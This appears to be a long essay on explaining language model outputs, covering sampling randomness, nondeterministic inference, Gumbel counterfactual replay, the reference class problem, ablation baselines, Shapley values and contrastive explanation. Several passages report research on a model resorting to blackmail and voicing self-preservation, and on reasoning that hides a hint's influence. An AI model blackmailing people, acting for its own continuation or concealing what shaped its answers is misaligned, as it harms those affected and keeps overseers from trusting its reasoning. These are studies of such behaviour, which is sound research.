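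Whether the probability or the draws better explain a result seems to depend on how easily a few draws could have changed it. If the model writes "Sydney" 1,170 times in 10,000 runs, a few draws could not have moved the total outside the range from 1,100 to 1,240, so listing the draws adds nothing to an explanation of why the total fell in that range. A single answer is like the finches, since one draw settled it. Strevens is also an elitist, meaning that he counts an explanation as best, other things equal, when it makes the outcome certain. His case for explaining 500 spins probabilistically therefore gives little reason to prefer the probability of 0.117 to the draw as an explanation of one "Sydney".

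### What somebody learns from the seed

Bhogal, in *Difference-making and Deterministic Chance*, offers a way to judge how much detail an explanation should contain. When an ice cube melts in warm water, we could cite the exact state of every molecule, which guaranteed the melting. But the ice would have melted from almost any other state too. Bhogal scores explanations on two scales:

- **Precision** is the proportion of cases with the cited fact in which that fact explains the outcome.
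- **Robustness** is the proportion of cases with the outcome in which the cited fact explains it.

The exact molecular state has perfect precision but almost no robustness. The warm water scores highly on both, so Bhogal prefers it.

We can score explanations of "Sydney" in the same way if we count only runs on the bare prompt and assume that each cited fact explains the answer whenever the two occur together. Suppose that the seed is one of 2³² equally likely numbers, or about 4.3 billion:

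| Cited fact | Precision | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt and the network | 0.117 | 1 |
| The same, plus the exact seed | 1 | about 1 in 500 million |
| The same, plus a draw between 0.867 and 0.984 | 1 | 1 |

A user who learns that the seed was 48,213 can reproduce the answer but can't tell which other seeds would give it. About 500 million seeds would give the same answer, and they may have nothing else in common. Bhogal doesn't allow an explanation to cite such an artificial collection.

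The draw is more informative. If it had been below 0.867, the same network would have written "Canberra", so citing the draw meets Woodward's condition for explaining a single outcome. The draw also explains why "Sydney" came up instead of "Canberra", a question that Railton said had no answer for a truly random process. If two users send the same prompt and get different cities, only the draw accounts for the difference.

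The draw matters less when the answer is "Canberra", because about 87 per cent of draws would have given that answer. We can leave the draw out of the explanation for much the same reason that we leave out the molecules in the ice. An explanation of "Sydney" loses most of its precision if it leaves out the draw.

Even then, the random draw explains very little about the model. It doesn't show why the model gives Sydney a probability of 0.117. A developer can't use it to make the wrong answer rarer either, because choosing new seeds would only change which runs produce that answer.

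### When the seed does not fix the answer

On most commercial services, the prompt, weights and seed don't fully determine the answer, because providers process requests in batches and the batching can change the output. Horace He measured this effect in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, using a temperature of 0, which amounts to greedy decoding. He got 80 different answers of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers had the same first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace, and the other eight with "New York City".

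The differences begin with rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a chip that does many calculations at once, and the result was identical every time. This is evidence against the explanation many engineers gave, that the differences arise because such chips finish their calculations in an unpredictable order.

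The main cause was batch size, the number of requests the software processes together, which depends on how busy the server is. Batch size changes the order in which the software adds numbers, and this shifts the logits slightly. When two tokens are almost tied, the shift can change which one ranks first. After Horace He rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, this raised the time for 1,000 short requests from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a faster version for SGLang, a program for running language models. It slows SGLang by about 34 per cent on average, and lets users set a seed for each request so that they can also repeat an answer at temperatures above 0.

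None of this variation is chance in Railton's sense, because the server would give the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests again. Other people's requests are like the unknown condition of the mononucleosis patients. A full explanation of one answer might therefore have to mention how busy the server was. For the invented model's one-word answer, this would matter only if the draw fell extremely close to a boundary such as 0.867. A tiny shift has many more opportunities to change a token in a long answer.

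### Replaying the same noise

If the draw is part of the explanation of a single answer, we can hold it fixed and ask what else made a difference. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) base their method on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between interventions and counterfactuals. Ablating a component and sampling again is an intervention, which shows how the altered model behaves. A counterfactual describes what the altered model would have written in a particular past run, with the same draw.

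Their method uses another way of sampling, the Gumbel-max trick. The sampler adds a separate random number to each token's logit and picks the token with the largest total:

output = the token i with the largest zᵢ + gᵢ, where P(gᵢ ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−x))

Here zᵢ is the token's logit and gᵢ is the random number, or noise. The second formula defines the Gumbel distribution. With noise from this distribution, each token wins with exactly its softmax probability at temperature 1.

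When nobody recorded the noise, Ravfogel and colleagues infer values that could have produced the observed answer. Suppose that the invented model wrote "Sydney", and we want to know what it would have written if Sydney's logit had been 0 instead of 2:

1. Draw Sydney's winning total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by the logarithm of the summed exponentials, which is log 62.99, or 4.14. Say that the total is 4.6.
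2. Draw a total for each other city from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that city's own logit, allowing only values below 4.6. Say that Canberra gets 3.7 and Melbourne gets 0.5.
3. Subtract the original logits to recover the noise, which is 2.6 for Sydney, −0.3 for Canberra and 0.5 for Melbourne.
4. Add this noise to the new logits. The totals are now 2.6, 3.7 and 0.5, so the model would have written "Canberra".

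Other noise values would also have produced "Sydney", and some of them would still do so after the change. Any noise that makes Sydney win with a logit of 0 also makes it win with a logit of 2. Sydney wins in 11.73% of runs before the change and 1.77% after it, so the change would have altered about 85% of the "Sydney" answers (1 − 1.77/11.73). Nearly all of those would have become "Canberra".

The user can now conclude, as they could not from the output distribution alone, that this particular answer would probably have been different without the component that adds 2 to Sydney's logit. With a record of the actual noise, an engineer could determine for certain whether it would have been different.

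*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that saves the random number generator's internal state before each token. This takes far less memory than saving a noise value for every token in the vocabulary. To change one token in a finished answer, the program keeps the text before it, inserts the replacement and uses the saved states to regenerate the original noise for each later position. Restarting the generator from the original seed at that point wouldn't work, because each later token would get the noise from a different position.

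"Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models" tests what happens when a response is edited and the rest is regenerated with the same random noise used to sample the original. One example is a story about a Captain Lyra who looks for a golden island. When the captain's name was changed to Maeve and the noise was fresh, the story departed from the original after a few words. With the original noise it stayed the same for longer, but Maeve wished for a lost love and got him back, whereas Lyra ended up alone. Deleting the word "trusty" from the description of the ship changed only the last few words. The paper also reports replacing single tokens in answers to 2,000 questions, and the text that followed was closer to the original with the original noise than with fresh noise.

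In another test, Llama 3 8B-Instruct made up census records for 114 people. The median income was the same for men and women. But when the researchers switched a person's sex and replayed the same noise, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose. Ordinary resampling could also have revealed such an average effect, but the replay adds a result for each invented person.

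Ravfogel and colleagues used replayed noise to look for side effects of editing a model. They altered GPT2-XL so that it placed the Louvre in Rome, and replayed text that began with the first five words of random Wikipedia sentences. This text was unrelated to the Louvre, but it changed by about 10 to 15 per cent. More recently, *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applied the technique to student writing. It records the noise behind a piece of work, changes the target score in the prompt, and replays the noise to get a better or worse version of it.

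### Two samplers with the same probabilities

The figure of 0.85 depends on how the sampler turns noise into tokens. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that two causal models can predict the same result for every intervention but different counterfactuals. The output distribution therefore doesn't determine what would have happened in a particular run.

For the cut in Sydney's logit, 0.85 is the lowest possible figure, because at most 0.0177 of runs can give "Sydney" both before and after the cut. Looking up a draw on the line also gives 0.85. Using fresh noise for the altered run would give 0.98, and other arrangements could raise the figure to as much as 1.

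The two samplers differ more sharply on other changes. Suppose again that the model wrote "Sydney", but we ablate the attention head that adds 2 to Canberra's logit. With Gumbel noise, the answer could not have changed, because Sydney's total stays the same and Canberra's falls. With the lookup, Canberra's stretch shrinks to 0.468 and Sydney's now runs from 0.468 to 0.937. The draws that originally gave "Sydney" lay between 0.867 and 0.984, and about 40 per cent of them now fall in Melbourne's stretch. So the head made no difference to this answer under Gumbel noise, but there is a 40 per cent chance that it did under the lookup, even though both samplers give the same probabilities before and after the ablation.

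Chatzi and colleagues favour Gumbel noise because it is counterfactually stable, meaning an answer changes only if some other token has become more probable relative to it. They also tested the lookup, which lacks this property. Texts replayed with the lookup were less similar to the originals than texts replayed with Gumbel noise, but more similar than texts made with fresh noise. Ravfogel and colleagues cite the precedent of psychologists, who have long modelled human choices as fixed preferences plus random noise.

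Neither reason is evidence of what would have happened on a particular server. The sampler is software, and whoever runs it can read the code. If it uses a lookup, the lookup determines what the model would have written, even if Gumbel noise gives tidier comparisons. Chatzi and colleagues avoid the problem because they generate the original text with the Gumbel sampler too. For text from an unknown sampler, the inferred counterfactual is only as reliable as the guess about how that sampler works.

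### Resampling from the middle of a long response

Replayed noise becomes less useful as the text gets longer. Once two versions of a response diverge, the noise that helped choose the word "treasure" in one may help choose a comma in the other. The result may still be what the software would have produced, but it can depend on where words happen to fall in the text, which has little to do with the meaning of the change. Macar and colleagues avoided this problem in the blackmail study by resampling with fresh noise from a chosen sentence onward, though this method can't show how the original run would have ended.

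In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) applied resampling to ten hard mathematics problems that a reasoning model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. For each problem, they took one chain of thought that reached the right answer and one that didn't. The chains averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 in which the model wrote a new sentence in its place. They discarded cases where the new sentence meant much the same as the old one, then measured the KL divergence between the two distributions of final answers.

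Sentences that set out a plan or went back on an earlier step had larger effects than sentences that did calculations. A simpler method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, ranked the calculations highest. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that an earlier sentence may already have made a calculation almost inevitable. The calculation would then still be necessary for the answer, but the plan would have made that answer likely.

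A model can also bring back an idea after a researcher has removed it. In the blackmail study, Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared anywhere in the rest of the text. Statements about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, taking about one to four attempts. When the researchers replaced each sentence only once, every kind of sentence seemed about equally important. The larger effect of plans appeared only when they removed the ideas completely.

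The effect of an inserted sentence also depends on where it came from. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns and similar thoughts into the model's chains of thought. Sentences they had written by hand or copied from other chains changed the rate of blackmail very little, and the model often ignored or quickly overrode them. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated blackmail entirely. An experiment that uses handwritten or copied sentences can therefore underestimate how much a thought matters when the model produces it itself.

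Resampling can also trace an influence that the response never mentions. Macar and colleagues chose 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, made a model more likely to give a particular wrong answer. For each question, they found a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then deleted the hint from the prompt and generated 100 continuations from the first sentence of the chain, 100 from the first two sentences, and so on. The hinted answer usually became gradually more common as they kept more of the chain. The hint had influenced many small choices in the reasoning. For example, the word "Wait", which the model often uses when it begins to reconsider, appeared 30 per cent less often when the prompt contained a hint.

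## Which population of inputs the probability refers to

Resampling one prompt many times gives the probability of an answer to that prompt. Most figures about a language model's behaviour cover many prompts and depend on the choice of prompts. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. To give a single case a probability, we assign it to a class of cases, called its reference class. Any case belongs to many classes, and these often give it different probabilities.

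The problem is clearest if a probability is a frequency in a long series of cases. A single event has no frequency of its own. As Salmon explains, the nineteenth-century logician John Venn and later Hans Reichenbach gave the event the frequency of some class it belongs to. In Salmon's example, we want the chance that John Smith will still be alive in ten years. We could count Americans, 42-year-old American men, or 42-year-old American steeplejacks with advanced lung cancer, and would expect a different answer each time.

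### Two rules for choosing a class

Reichenbach recommended "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". Salmon objects that narrowness and reliability conflict, because a narrower class resembles the individual case more closely but has fewer members, which makes its statistics less reliable. Reichenbach accepted that his rule didn't give each event a unique probability. He held that probabilities strictly apply only to series, and that practical considerations often decide which series we use for a single event.

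Salmon's rule is to choose the broadest homogeneous class, where a class is homogeneous if no further factor can divide it into parts with different probabilities. Under this rule, the choice of class depends on Smith's cancer but not on his blue eyes or his car's licence plate number.

Salmon admits that two such classes can conflict. Suppose someone draws balls from an urn, and red comes up in a quarter of the prime-numbered draws and three quarters of the even-numbered ones, with no further pattern in either series. The second draw belongs to both series. Because 2 is the only even prime, there is no series of draws that are both even and prime, and so no frequency we could use to choose between one quarter and three quarters for that draw.

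Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, discuss a less artificial case. Of the 1,000 people at a rodeo, only ten paid. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian Boy Scout. The chance that he failed to pay is 99 per cent if we class him with everybody there, 33 per cent if we class him with the Canadians and 10 per cent if we class him with the Scouts. (These particular numbers do settle the question, though only if we combine them. Nine Scouts and two Canadians would make eleven payers, but only ten people paid, so one payer was both, and that must be Alfred.)

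### Hájek's argument

The philosopher Alan Hájek argues that the problem remains even if we stop treating probabilities as frequencies. If a probability is the share of equally possible cases in which something happens, we have to decide which cases to include. If it measures how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, it changes with the evidence. If it is a physical tendency, we have to say which set-up has the tendency. Salmon likewise thought everything he wrote about choosing a reference class applied to describing the set-up.

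Treating probabilities as degrees of belief doesn't help much either, because someone who wants their beliefs to fit the statistics must still choose which statistics to use. The philosopher Jonathan Fuller proposed interpreting doctors' probabilities for individual patients this way. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies that Fuller has misidentified the issue. A theory can avoid the problem by allowing any consistent set of beliefs, but Hájek calls such accounts "no-theory" theories because they don't make clear why anyone should let these probabilities guide their decisions.

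Hájek then divides the problem in two. One part is the metaphysical question of what the probability of a single event really is. Hájek answers that an event has a probability only given some condition. Smith's chance of surviving given that he is American and his chance given that he has lung cancer are both correct, and they don't contradict each other.

Textbooks usually define a conditional probability by a ratio:

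P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Hájek would treat the left-hand side as basic. *Conditional Probabilities*, Easwaran's survey, reports the argument that this formula sometimes gets conditional probabilities wrong. For one thing, it gives no answer when P(B) is zero. If a meteorite is equally likely to land anywhere on a perfect globe, the probability that it lands exactly on the equator is zero. Yet if it does land there, the chance that it lands in the western hemisphere is clearly one half.

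Hájek concedes that the other, epistemological part of the problem remains. An insurer who accepts that all of Smith's probabilities are correct still has to choose one to price a policy.

### Four figures for one wrong answer

For a language model, we can often make this choice by looking at the question. Suppose a company checks 10,000 of the invented model's answers about capitals and finds 200 wrong. The model got 110 wrong out of the 1,000 requests where the capital is not the country's largest city, and 90 wrong out of the other 9,000. One of the wrong answers was "Sydney", in reply to the bare prompt about Australia.

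| Condition | Probability of a wrong answer | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a capital | 2% | How often do users get a wrong capital? |
| The capital is not the largest city | 11% | What kind of request causes trouble? |
| The exact prompt and settings | 13.3% | How likely was the model to get this request wrong? |
| The same, plus the seed | 0 or 100% | Did this run have to go wrong? |

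A company deciding whether to release the product needs the 2 per cent figure. A developer who wants to reduce the errors learns more from the 11 per cent, because the error rate for the other requests is 1 per cent. The requests with the higher rate are a tenth of the total but produce 55 per cent of the errors, which suggests that the network confuses capitals with large cities. But 11 per cent is an average over different countries. If 300 of those 1,000 requests were the bare prompt about Australia, they would account for about 40 of the 110 errors, and the other 700 would have an error rate of 10 per cent.

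The 13.3 per cent comes from the model's output distribution. Reichenbach's rule and Salmon's rule both lead to this figure if we leave the seed aside. The class can be narrow and the statistics still reliable, because the logits give the exact figure, and an estimate from 10,000 runs would probably be within 0.7 percentage points of it. Overlapping classes cause no difficulty either, because if a request belongs to two classes with different error rates, we can run the model on that request and ignore both rates.

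None of this is possible for a patient. Roth and Tolbert imagine estimating the chance that a woman called Alice will die within a year. Nobody else is identical to her in every way, so we have to count people who differ from her, and we can choose them in many ways. They also point out that no finite amount of data could show that a class is homogeneous in Salmon's sense, because that would mean checking every possible way of dividing it.

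We know what a language model takes as input, so we don't need to infer from data what can affect its probabilities. The user's age or mood can't affect them unless something in the text reveals it. The full prompt is therefore a natural place to stop narrowing the population, apart from the small effects of batching. The full prompt includes the earlier conversation in a chat and the hidden instructions that many applications add, so two people who type the same question may have different probabilities of getting a wrong answer.

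### Why not go on to the seed?

A rule that always preferred narrower classes would keep narrowing the class even after it was limited to a single prompt. In *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, Thorn illustrates the result with a neighbour's dog called Flint. The narrowest class that contains Flint has no other members. The frequency of any trait in that class is 0 or 1, so the rule could never give a probability in between.

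Henry Kyburg solved this by stating what we know about a frequency as a range. Suppose that a quarter of Californians have a university degree, and we know only that the figure for southern Californians is between 10 and 40 per cent. Kyburg lets us use the figure of one quarter for a southern Californian, because the vaguer range doesn't conflict with it. For the class containing only Flint, we know in advance only that the frequency is somewhere from 0 to 1, so that class never overrides a more informative one.

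Similarly, if we don't know the seed, we know only that something had already settled the answer, so 13.3 per cent remains the best figure for that request. If the company recorded the seed, the figure would become 100 per cent under Hempel's requirement of maximal specificity. That is the right figure for explaining this one run, but a developer studying the network should still use 13.3 per cent.

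### The texts used to describe a component

The exact prompt determines the probability of an output, but it isn't enough to determine what a component of the model does. Researchers often describe a neuron by looking at the texts that activate it most, so the description depends on which texts they search. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) gives an example from BERT, an early language model. In one dataset, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 suggested that it responds to song titles. Two other datasets suggested two different interpretations, with the model unchanged. The paper therefore distinguishes patterns that hold within one dataset from patterns that hold generally.

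The choice of dataset may not be the only cause. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) also attributes the problem to looking only at the strongest activations, which it describes as an unreliable test. Figures in Oskin's *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) support this criticism. Oskin trained a small language model and ranked 512 tokens by how strongly each activated a given neuron. For a typical neuron, the top eight tokens accounted for only 18 per cent of the total response.

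Even those eight tokens depended on the sample of text. When Oskin placed the tokens in eight passages and then repeated the test with eight others, the two lists agreed 64 per cent of the time. With 96 passages in each sample, they agreed 86 per cent of the time. The tokens also depended on the way of averaging. One method finds the tokens that activate a neuron most strongly on average, and another finds those that most consistently rank near the top. Their lists agreed 63 per cent of the time, compared with 1.5 per cent by chance. More text would reduce the disagreement between samples, but it wouldn't remove the disagreement between methods, because they measure different things.

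A different sample can also change which components an explanation cites. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how five models copy a token from earlier in a prompt. If the prompt is "A B C D", some other tokens and then "A B C", the model should continue with D. The researchers divided words into four bands by frequency in the training text and added a mixed set. For each set, they used an automated method to find the circuit, meaning the connections between components that the model needs for the task. They did this three times per set in each model, which gave 75 circuits.

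In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared only 38.5 per cent of their combined connections, and two from different bands shared 36.6 per cent. Most of the variation therefore came from repeating the search with new samples, and only a little from how common the words were.

The circuits nevertheless seemed to do the same thing. Adding connections found in only one band improved performance on other bands 81 to 97 per cent as much as on that band. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small networks to follow two different rules, and the tests distinguished the two mechanisms. An explanation can therefore change with the dataset even when the model uses the same mechanism.

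The choice of words still affected how widely a circuit applied. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1 per cent on more common words, while circuits found with more common words scored only 71.7 per cent on rarer ones. The circuits from rarer words probably did better because they were larger and included most of the connections in the others. On a grammar task, where the circuits from rarer words were not consistently larger, this asymmetry did not appear in most of the models.

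### The baseline in an ablation

When researchers ablate a component, they commonly use one of three baselines:

- **Zero ablation** sets the activation to 0.
- **Mean ablation** uses its average over a set of reference prompts.
- **Resample ablation** uses its value on another prompt.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes zero as arbitrary, because there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral state for a component. The other two methods require a choice of prompts. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference between zero and mean ablation by splitting an attention head's output into its average over the reference prompts and its deviation from that average on the current prompt. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation.

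This can change how important a component appears. Take the attention head that adds 2 to Canberra's logit when a prompt asks for Australia's capital, and suppose that it adds nothing when a prompt mentions Australia without asking for the capital:

| Baseline | Head's contribution | Probability of "Canberra" |
|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 2 | 0.867 |
| Zero | 0 | 0.468 |
| Mean over prompts about Australia, half of which ask for the capital | 1 | 0.705 |
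| A random prompt from the same set | 0 or 2 | 0.67 on average |
| Mean over prompts that all ask for the capital | 2 | 0.867 |

With the last baseline, the head appears to do nothing, which is correct for the narrow comparison being made. The head does the same thing on every request for the capital, so it doesn't explain why the model treats this one differently from the others, though it does explain why the model treats it differently from other prompts about Australia.

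In real models, the choice of baseline sometimes makes little difference. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the 1 per cent of units most involved in various points of grammar and compared how much accuracy fell under zero ablation and mean ablation. The two sets of results correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in five models, but at 0.766 in Gemma and only 0.541 in GPT-2. In the five models, the average activations were almost zero, so the two methods inserted nearly the same number. In GPT-2, the averages were often far enough from zero to affect the results. Researchers can check the average activations before they choose a baseline.

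The choice of baseline can also affect whether an effect appears. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether connections found only in one frequency band helped that band more than the others. Under resample ablation they did, by a small but statistically significant amount in every model. Under mean ablation the advantage was not significant in any model, and under zero ablation it almost vanished. They concluded that the advantage came from the ablation method. The mean ablation result is better evidence for this, because zero ablation reduced the largest models' accuracy almost to chance, leaving little room for a difference.

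### The background data in Shapley values

The same choice arises when researchers explain an output by parts of the input, such as words. A common method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the parts in the set S are present. The contribution of part i to that set is

v(S and i) − v(S)

The Shapley value of i is a weighted average of this difference over all possible sets of the other parts. But a network needs a complete input, so the missing parts must be replaced. SHAP, a widely used method, draws the replacements from a background dataset, as *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes.

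In the Opera House example, the model answers "Sydney" with a probability of 0.6 if the prompt mentions the building and 0.117 if it doesn't. If the mention is the only part we assess, its Shapley value is 0.6 minus the average probability under the replacements. For the same model and prompt, this value is 0.483 if no background prompt mentions the Opera House, 0.435 if a tenth of them do, as in the original traffic, and 0.242 if half do.

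*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that choosing zero, the mean or the median as a fixed replacement can also shift the results, because tabular data rarely has a neutral value. Language has the same difficulty. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) describes a classifier that judged the review "plot is fun but confusing" to be negative. With randomly chosen replacements, "confusing" and "fun" were always correctly ranked as the most influential words, but "plot" and "but" were usually misranked. Replacements chosen to fit the remaining words could also lead to "plot" and "but" being misranked.

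*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that it is acceptable for a Shapley value to depend on the baseline, because different baselines correspond to different questions. But reporting the value without saying how the missing parts were filled in is a mistake, because it leaves the quantity undefined. For example, if two features always vary together, replacing one independently of the other can give a value that differs by any factor from the one we get by keeping them consistent. Hájek's point about probability applies here too, since a component or a word has an importance only relative to a baseline.

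Tests of faithfulness may not show which baseline to use. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which applies Shapley values to networks that solve physics problems, advises researchers to report the baseline because different baselines can produce uncorrelated importance maps. In its tests, however, changing the baseline made no meaningful difference to how faithful the explanations were. Researchers have to choose the baseline to fit their question, as with the four figures for the wrong capital.

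### Reconciling two sets of predictions

Sometimes nobody can look up the right probability, and two equally accurate statistical models assign the same person very different probabilities. Some philosophers have hoped that neural networks would solve the reference class problem by finding the right groupings themselves. Roth and Tolbert reply that equally accurate networks often give different predictions for the same individual. They argue that these differences can help when used with Reconcile, a method they published with Scott Weinstein in 2023.

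Suppose that the company has two programs that predict whether the language model will answer a request wrongly, and that they see only the request. Program A gives every request a 2 per cent chance of a wrong answer. Program B gives 20 per cent when the capital is not the largest city and 0 per cent otherwise. Both predict 200 errors in 10,000 requests, which is correct. Reconcile works as follows:

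1. Choose a tolerance, say 5 percentage points, and find the requests on which the programs differ by more than that. Here, these are the 1,000 requests where the capital is not the largest city.
2. Separate the requests on which A's prediction is higher from those on which B's is higher, and take the larger group. Here, B's is higher on all of them.
3. Compare each program's average prediction in that group with what happened. The averages are 2 and 20 per cent, so they can't both be close to the truth. The actual rate was 11 per cent, so both are wrong by 9 points.
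4. Correct any program that is wrong on that group, and start again.

After one round, both programs predict 11 per cent for these requests. Their predictions for the other requests still differ by 2 percentage points, which is within the tolerance, so the process stops.

Each correction reduces a model's average squared error by at least a certain amount, and that error can't fall below zero, so the process always ends. Roth and Tolbert consider two models with an average squared error of at most 0.1. They estimate that, ignoring constant factors, about 800 rounds of correction and 34,000 data points are enough to make the models agree to within 5 points on 95 per cent of cases, with 95 per cent confidence. The number of data points doesn't depend on how complicated the models are or how much information they use about each person.

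This prevents widespread disagreement between equally well-supported models, but Roth and Tolbert stress that it doesn't solve the problem for individuals. The two models may still disagree about one person in twenty, and Alice may be that person. Even when they agree, they may both be wrong about her. In the same way, both of the company's programs now give the bare prompt about Australia an 11 per cent chance of a wrong answer, although the language model's own probability is 13.3 per cent.

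Reconcile also can't help choose between two explanations that make the same predictions, because it works only on disagreements. Two of the circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found could share few connections and still predict the same tokens.

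## How to explain an output that was improbable

On the bare prompt about Australia, the invented model writes "Sydney" with a probability of only 0.117. A user who gets that answer will usually want to know why the model didn't write "Canberra". This is a contrastive question, one of the form "why this rather than that?" Railton held that such questions have no answer when the outcome is a matter of chance. Other philosophers think these questions can be answered, but disagree about what an answer requires.

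Lipton's *Making a Difference* shows why the contrast matters. When India has a famine, a drought may explain why the famine came this year rather than last year. It doesn't explain why India had a famine when another country with the same drought did not, though a failure to store food might. Lipton also imagines a car belching black smoke. Many causes of the smoke also keep the engine running, so removing one of them might only stop the car. Asking why the car is smoking rather than running normally helps identify the causes worth fixing. Similarly, the parts of a language model that process the word "Australia" help produce both "Sydney" and "Canberra", so they don't explain why the model produced one rather than the other.

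### Two tests for a contrastive explanation

Hitchcock (1999), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, argues that nobody can consistently accept explanations of chance outcomes and reject contrastive ones. On Hitchcock's account, a factor X is relevant to "why E rather than A?" if

P(E | X and (E or A)) ≠ P(E | E or A)

In other words, we consider only the cases in which E or A occurred, and ask whether X changes E's share of them.

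Suppose an experimenter picks a random half of the runs and ablates the component that adds 2 to Sydney's logit. Among the runs that give either Sydney or Canberra, Sydney's share is 0.069 overall, 0.119 with the component intact and 0.018 with it ablated. The component is therefore relevant to why the model wrote "Sydney" rather than "Canberra".

Sydney's share depends only on the gap between the two logits:

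P(Sydney | Sydney or Canberra) = 1 / (1 + exp((z_Canberra − z_Sydney) / T))

A component that added 2 to both cities' logits would therefore be irrelevant to this contrast. It would be relevant to "why Sydney rather than Melbourne?", because removing it would lower Sydney's share of those two answers from 0.88 to 0.5. Researchers who measure the difference between two logits in a patching experiment are in effect applying Hitchcock's test.

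Sober, in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*, objects that the test treats both outcomes alike. Anything that changes Sydney's share also changes Canberra's, so the component is equally relevant to "why Canberra rather than Sydney?", even though it makes "Canberra" less likely. Sober thinks that relevance in Hitchcock's sense is not enough for an explanation. To explain why E happened rather than A, X must meet two conditions:

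- X describes what caused E and what caused A not to happen. (Sober treats a cause as something that raises the probability of its effect.)
- Given X, E was more probable than A.

The component and the rest of the network together give Sydney a probability of 0.117 and Canberra 0.867, so they don't explain why the model wrote "Sydney" rather than "Canberra". They can explain why the model wrote "Sydney" rather than "Melbourne", which had a probability of 0.016. The component also meets the causal condition for this contrast, because it raises Sydney's probability and slightly lowers Melbourne's.

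Sober uses a coin to show why raising an outcome's probability isn't enough to explain it. Suppose you toss a fair coin instead of one biased towards tails, and it lands heads. Your choice of coin made heads more likely, but it doesn't explain why you got heads rather than tails. Similarly, the component makes "Sydney" more likely without making it the likelier answer.

Sober agrees with the egalitarians that improbable outcomes can have explanations, and sets no minimum probability. Sober's verdicts don't depend on the temperature, because changing the temperature never changes which of two tokens is more probable. The temperature does affect how good the explanation is if we measure this, as Sober suggests, by the difference between the two probabilities. For "Canberra" rather than "Sydney", the difference is 0.96 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.75 at 1 and 0.42 at 2.

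The test still has a sharp boundary. If Sydney's logit rose from just below Canberra's to just above it, "Sydney rather than Canberra" would gain an explanation although the probabilities had hardly changed. This is less troubling if we also measure the difference between the logits, because the new explanation would be very weak.

Hitchcock's test suits a developer who wants to know what shifts the odds between two answers. Sober's is closer to what the user wants, because a user who learns that a component raised Sydney's share from 0.018 to 0.119 may still wonder why the model gave the less likely answer instead of the more likely one. The random draw can explain that. This fits Sober's argument that a true deterministic theory explains every such contrast, while a probabilistic theory often explains only some.

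### An unlucky draw or a rare prompt

We can also contrast two separate cases. In one of Lipton's examples, we explain why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis by finding that only Smith had untreated syphilis. When a language model produces a rare and dangerous answer, we can compare that run with other runs on the same prompt or with runs on other prompts.

Suppose that two models each give a dangerous answer to one request in 10,000:

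- **Model A** has a probability of 0.0001 of giving it on every prompt.
- **Model B** has a probability of 0.9 of giving it on an unusual prompt that one user in 9,000 sends, and almost never gives it otherwise.

Dangerous answers would appear at the same rate in both models' logs, but a safety team could tell the models apart by taking a prompt that led to a dangerous answer and running it another 100 times. Model A would have only a 1 per cent chance of repeating the answer at all, while Model B would repeat it about 90 times. The team should leave the original answer out of the count because it chose the prompt for that answer.

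For Model A, nothing about the prompt explains why this request went wrong and others didn't. The team can explain why the output distribution gives dangerous answers a probability of 0.0001, and can cite the random draw to explain the single answer. For Model B, the team should look for what distinguishes the unusual prompt from ordinary ones and the components that respond to that difference. The prompt and the network explain why the model gave the dangerous answer rather than a safe one, even by Sober's test, because the dangerous answer was the more probable of the two.

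The remedies also differ. Greedy decoding would eliminate Model A's dangerous answers, as long as some safe answer is always more probable. But it would make Model B give the dangerous answer every time on the unusual prompt, if that answer is a single token.

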